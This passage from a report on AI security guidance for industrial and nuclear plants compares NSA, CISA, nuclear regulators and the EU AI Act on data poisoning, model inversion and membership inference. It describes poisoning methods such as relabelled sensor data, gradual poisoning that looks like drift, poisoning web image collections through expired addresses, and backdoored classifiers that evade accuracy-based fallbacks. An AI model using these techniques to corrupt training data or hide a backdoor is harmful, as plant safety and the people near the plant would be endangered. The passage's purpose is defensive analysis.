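3. Have the original data digitally signed, and have each later revision signed by the person who made it.
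4. Check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

In the pump example, suppose an intruder breaks into the database and changes 40 labels from "dangerous" to "normal". The hash no longer matches, and training stops. If an engineer with permission to edit the labels makes the same changes and signs them, the check succeeds, because a signature shows who approved a label and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the label is right. An investigator would still be able to see from the ledger who made the changes.

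Some of the agencies' other advice looks weaker in light of the experiments described earlier. NSA writes that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. Kravchik's group tested gradual poisoning, which an operator following this rule could mistake for drift. The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber poisoned records, if there are few of them. Anthropic's experiment with 250 poisoned documents suggests that this may not protect a language model.

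For models from outside suppliers, NSA recommends asking for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised data. Models trained on web data are at risk because some public image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison one such collection could cost as little as $60. A supplier that had not noticed the replaced pictures could still sign the certificate honestly.

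The agencies give less space to leaks. They define model inversion and mention differential privacy as a protection against membership inference. They note that differential privacy can make a model less accurate. They also recommend giving a model's outputs the same security classification as its inputs. A plant that restricts access to its historian would then apply the same restrictions to the dashboard that shows the model's outputs.

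### Human oversight and fail-safe operation

The operational technology (OT) guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 deals mainly with what happens after a model gives a wrong answer. The agencies say that all actions under it are voluntary. They advise plants to train operators to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses, and to keep up the skills needed to run equipment by hand. If AI changes control logic, they recommend points where a person has to intervene. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

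CISA also wants every process that uses AI to have a fallback, such as conventional automation or manual control. Plants should set performance and safety thresholds in advance and switch to the fallback when the AI no longer meets them. This should work against a model that has become generally inaccurate, but it would work less well against a backdoor, since INL's poisoned reactor classifier was more accurate on clean data than the original. A plant would have a better chance of catching a backdoor if it also compared individual outputs with an independent calculation.

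Several recommendations concern suppliers. A plant should know which of its devices contain AI and where the models run, and should be able to switch AI features off. It should also control whether the supplier may train on its data, and be told if the supplier discovers that a model can give harmful advice. A plant can make these measures binding by writing them into the supplier's contract.

The table compares the texts that address AI security most directly. Only the AI Act creates new legal duties.

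| Text | Who must follow it | Data poisoning | Model inversion | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNSC, ONR and NRC, September 2024 | Nobody | Mentioned as a way to target a system, but not by name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Named; measures required where appropriate | Covered as a confidentiality attack | Covered in the same way; named in recital 76 |
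| NSA, May 2025 | Nobody | Named, with detailed measures | Defined, with brief advice | Mentioned with differential privacy |
| CISA on OT, December 2025 | Nobody | Named as a threat to plan for | Not named, but includes a warning that models can retain plant data | Not named |

The emphasis on poisoning is reasonable for a hazardous plant, because a leak alone cannot cause an accident.

### Does network separation already cover the risk?

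Standards such as IEC 61511 had rules for keeping safety systems apart from other networks long before industrial plants used machine learning. The NRC's 2009 rule (10 CFR 73.54) requires US nuclear power plants to protect computers with safety functions against cyberattacks, including attacks on the integrity or confidentiality of their data. Operators commonly use links that let data leave the most protected networks but not enter them.

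If these barriers work, a poisoned model outside them cannot stop a reactor from tripping. The same reasoning applies to a model that controls equipment through a conventional limiter. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the cooling valve for a reaction, and the limiter keeps the valve at least 40% open. If engineers have shown that 40% is always enough to keep the reaction stable, they do not need to trust the model or its labels. CNSC, ONR and NRC similarly suggest placing trust in the wider system rather than in the AI component.

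Relying on the existing rules also has some regulatory support. ONR (2026), working with other UK regulators, tested two AI applications for the nuclear industry and concluded that companies could safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under those rules. However, both applications analysed images or video. A label on a three-year-old pressure reading is harder to recheck than one on a photograph of a suspect weld, which an inspector can look at again.

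However, network separation controls only where signals can travel, and training data and its effects also travel through people. Readings leave the plant through a one-way link, a contractor labels them and a supplier trains a model on them. The result may come back as a software update or as a number in an engineer's report. If that number is a corrupted trip limit, a technician with full authority to do so enters it into the safety system, even though the network barrier has worked as intended. According to VCDNP's *IoT Expert Report* (2026), the nuclear industry is increasingly exploring networked sensors combined with AI, so more data may take this route.

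Separation protects confidentiality even less. A one-way link still sends data out, and if a supplier trains a model on that data, anyone who can query the model may learn something about the plant. Only contracts and access controls at the supplier can prevent that.

The argument for the existing rules is therefore strong for a model that only watches live data or works within proven limits, as long as the safety system's settings do not depend on it, but weak for offline analysis that feeds into those settings. The general duty to control risks still applies to that analysis, yet an operator could meet every rule on network separation without asking who labelled the data used to set a trip limit.

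Plants could close most of this gap with a procedure they already have. Engineers normally need a documented reason and a second person's approval to change a trip limit. A plant could require the same for changes to the labels and labelling rules behind any model used to set a trip limit, and keep the signed records that NSA recommends. It could also calculate the limit without machine learning, using physical equations or tests that did not supply the training data. If the two results disagreed, engineers would have a reason to check the labels before anyone changed the safety system.
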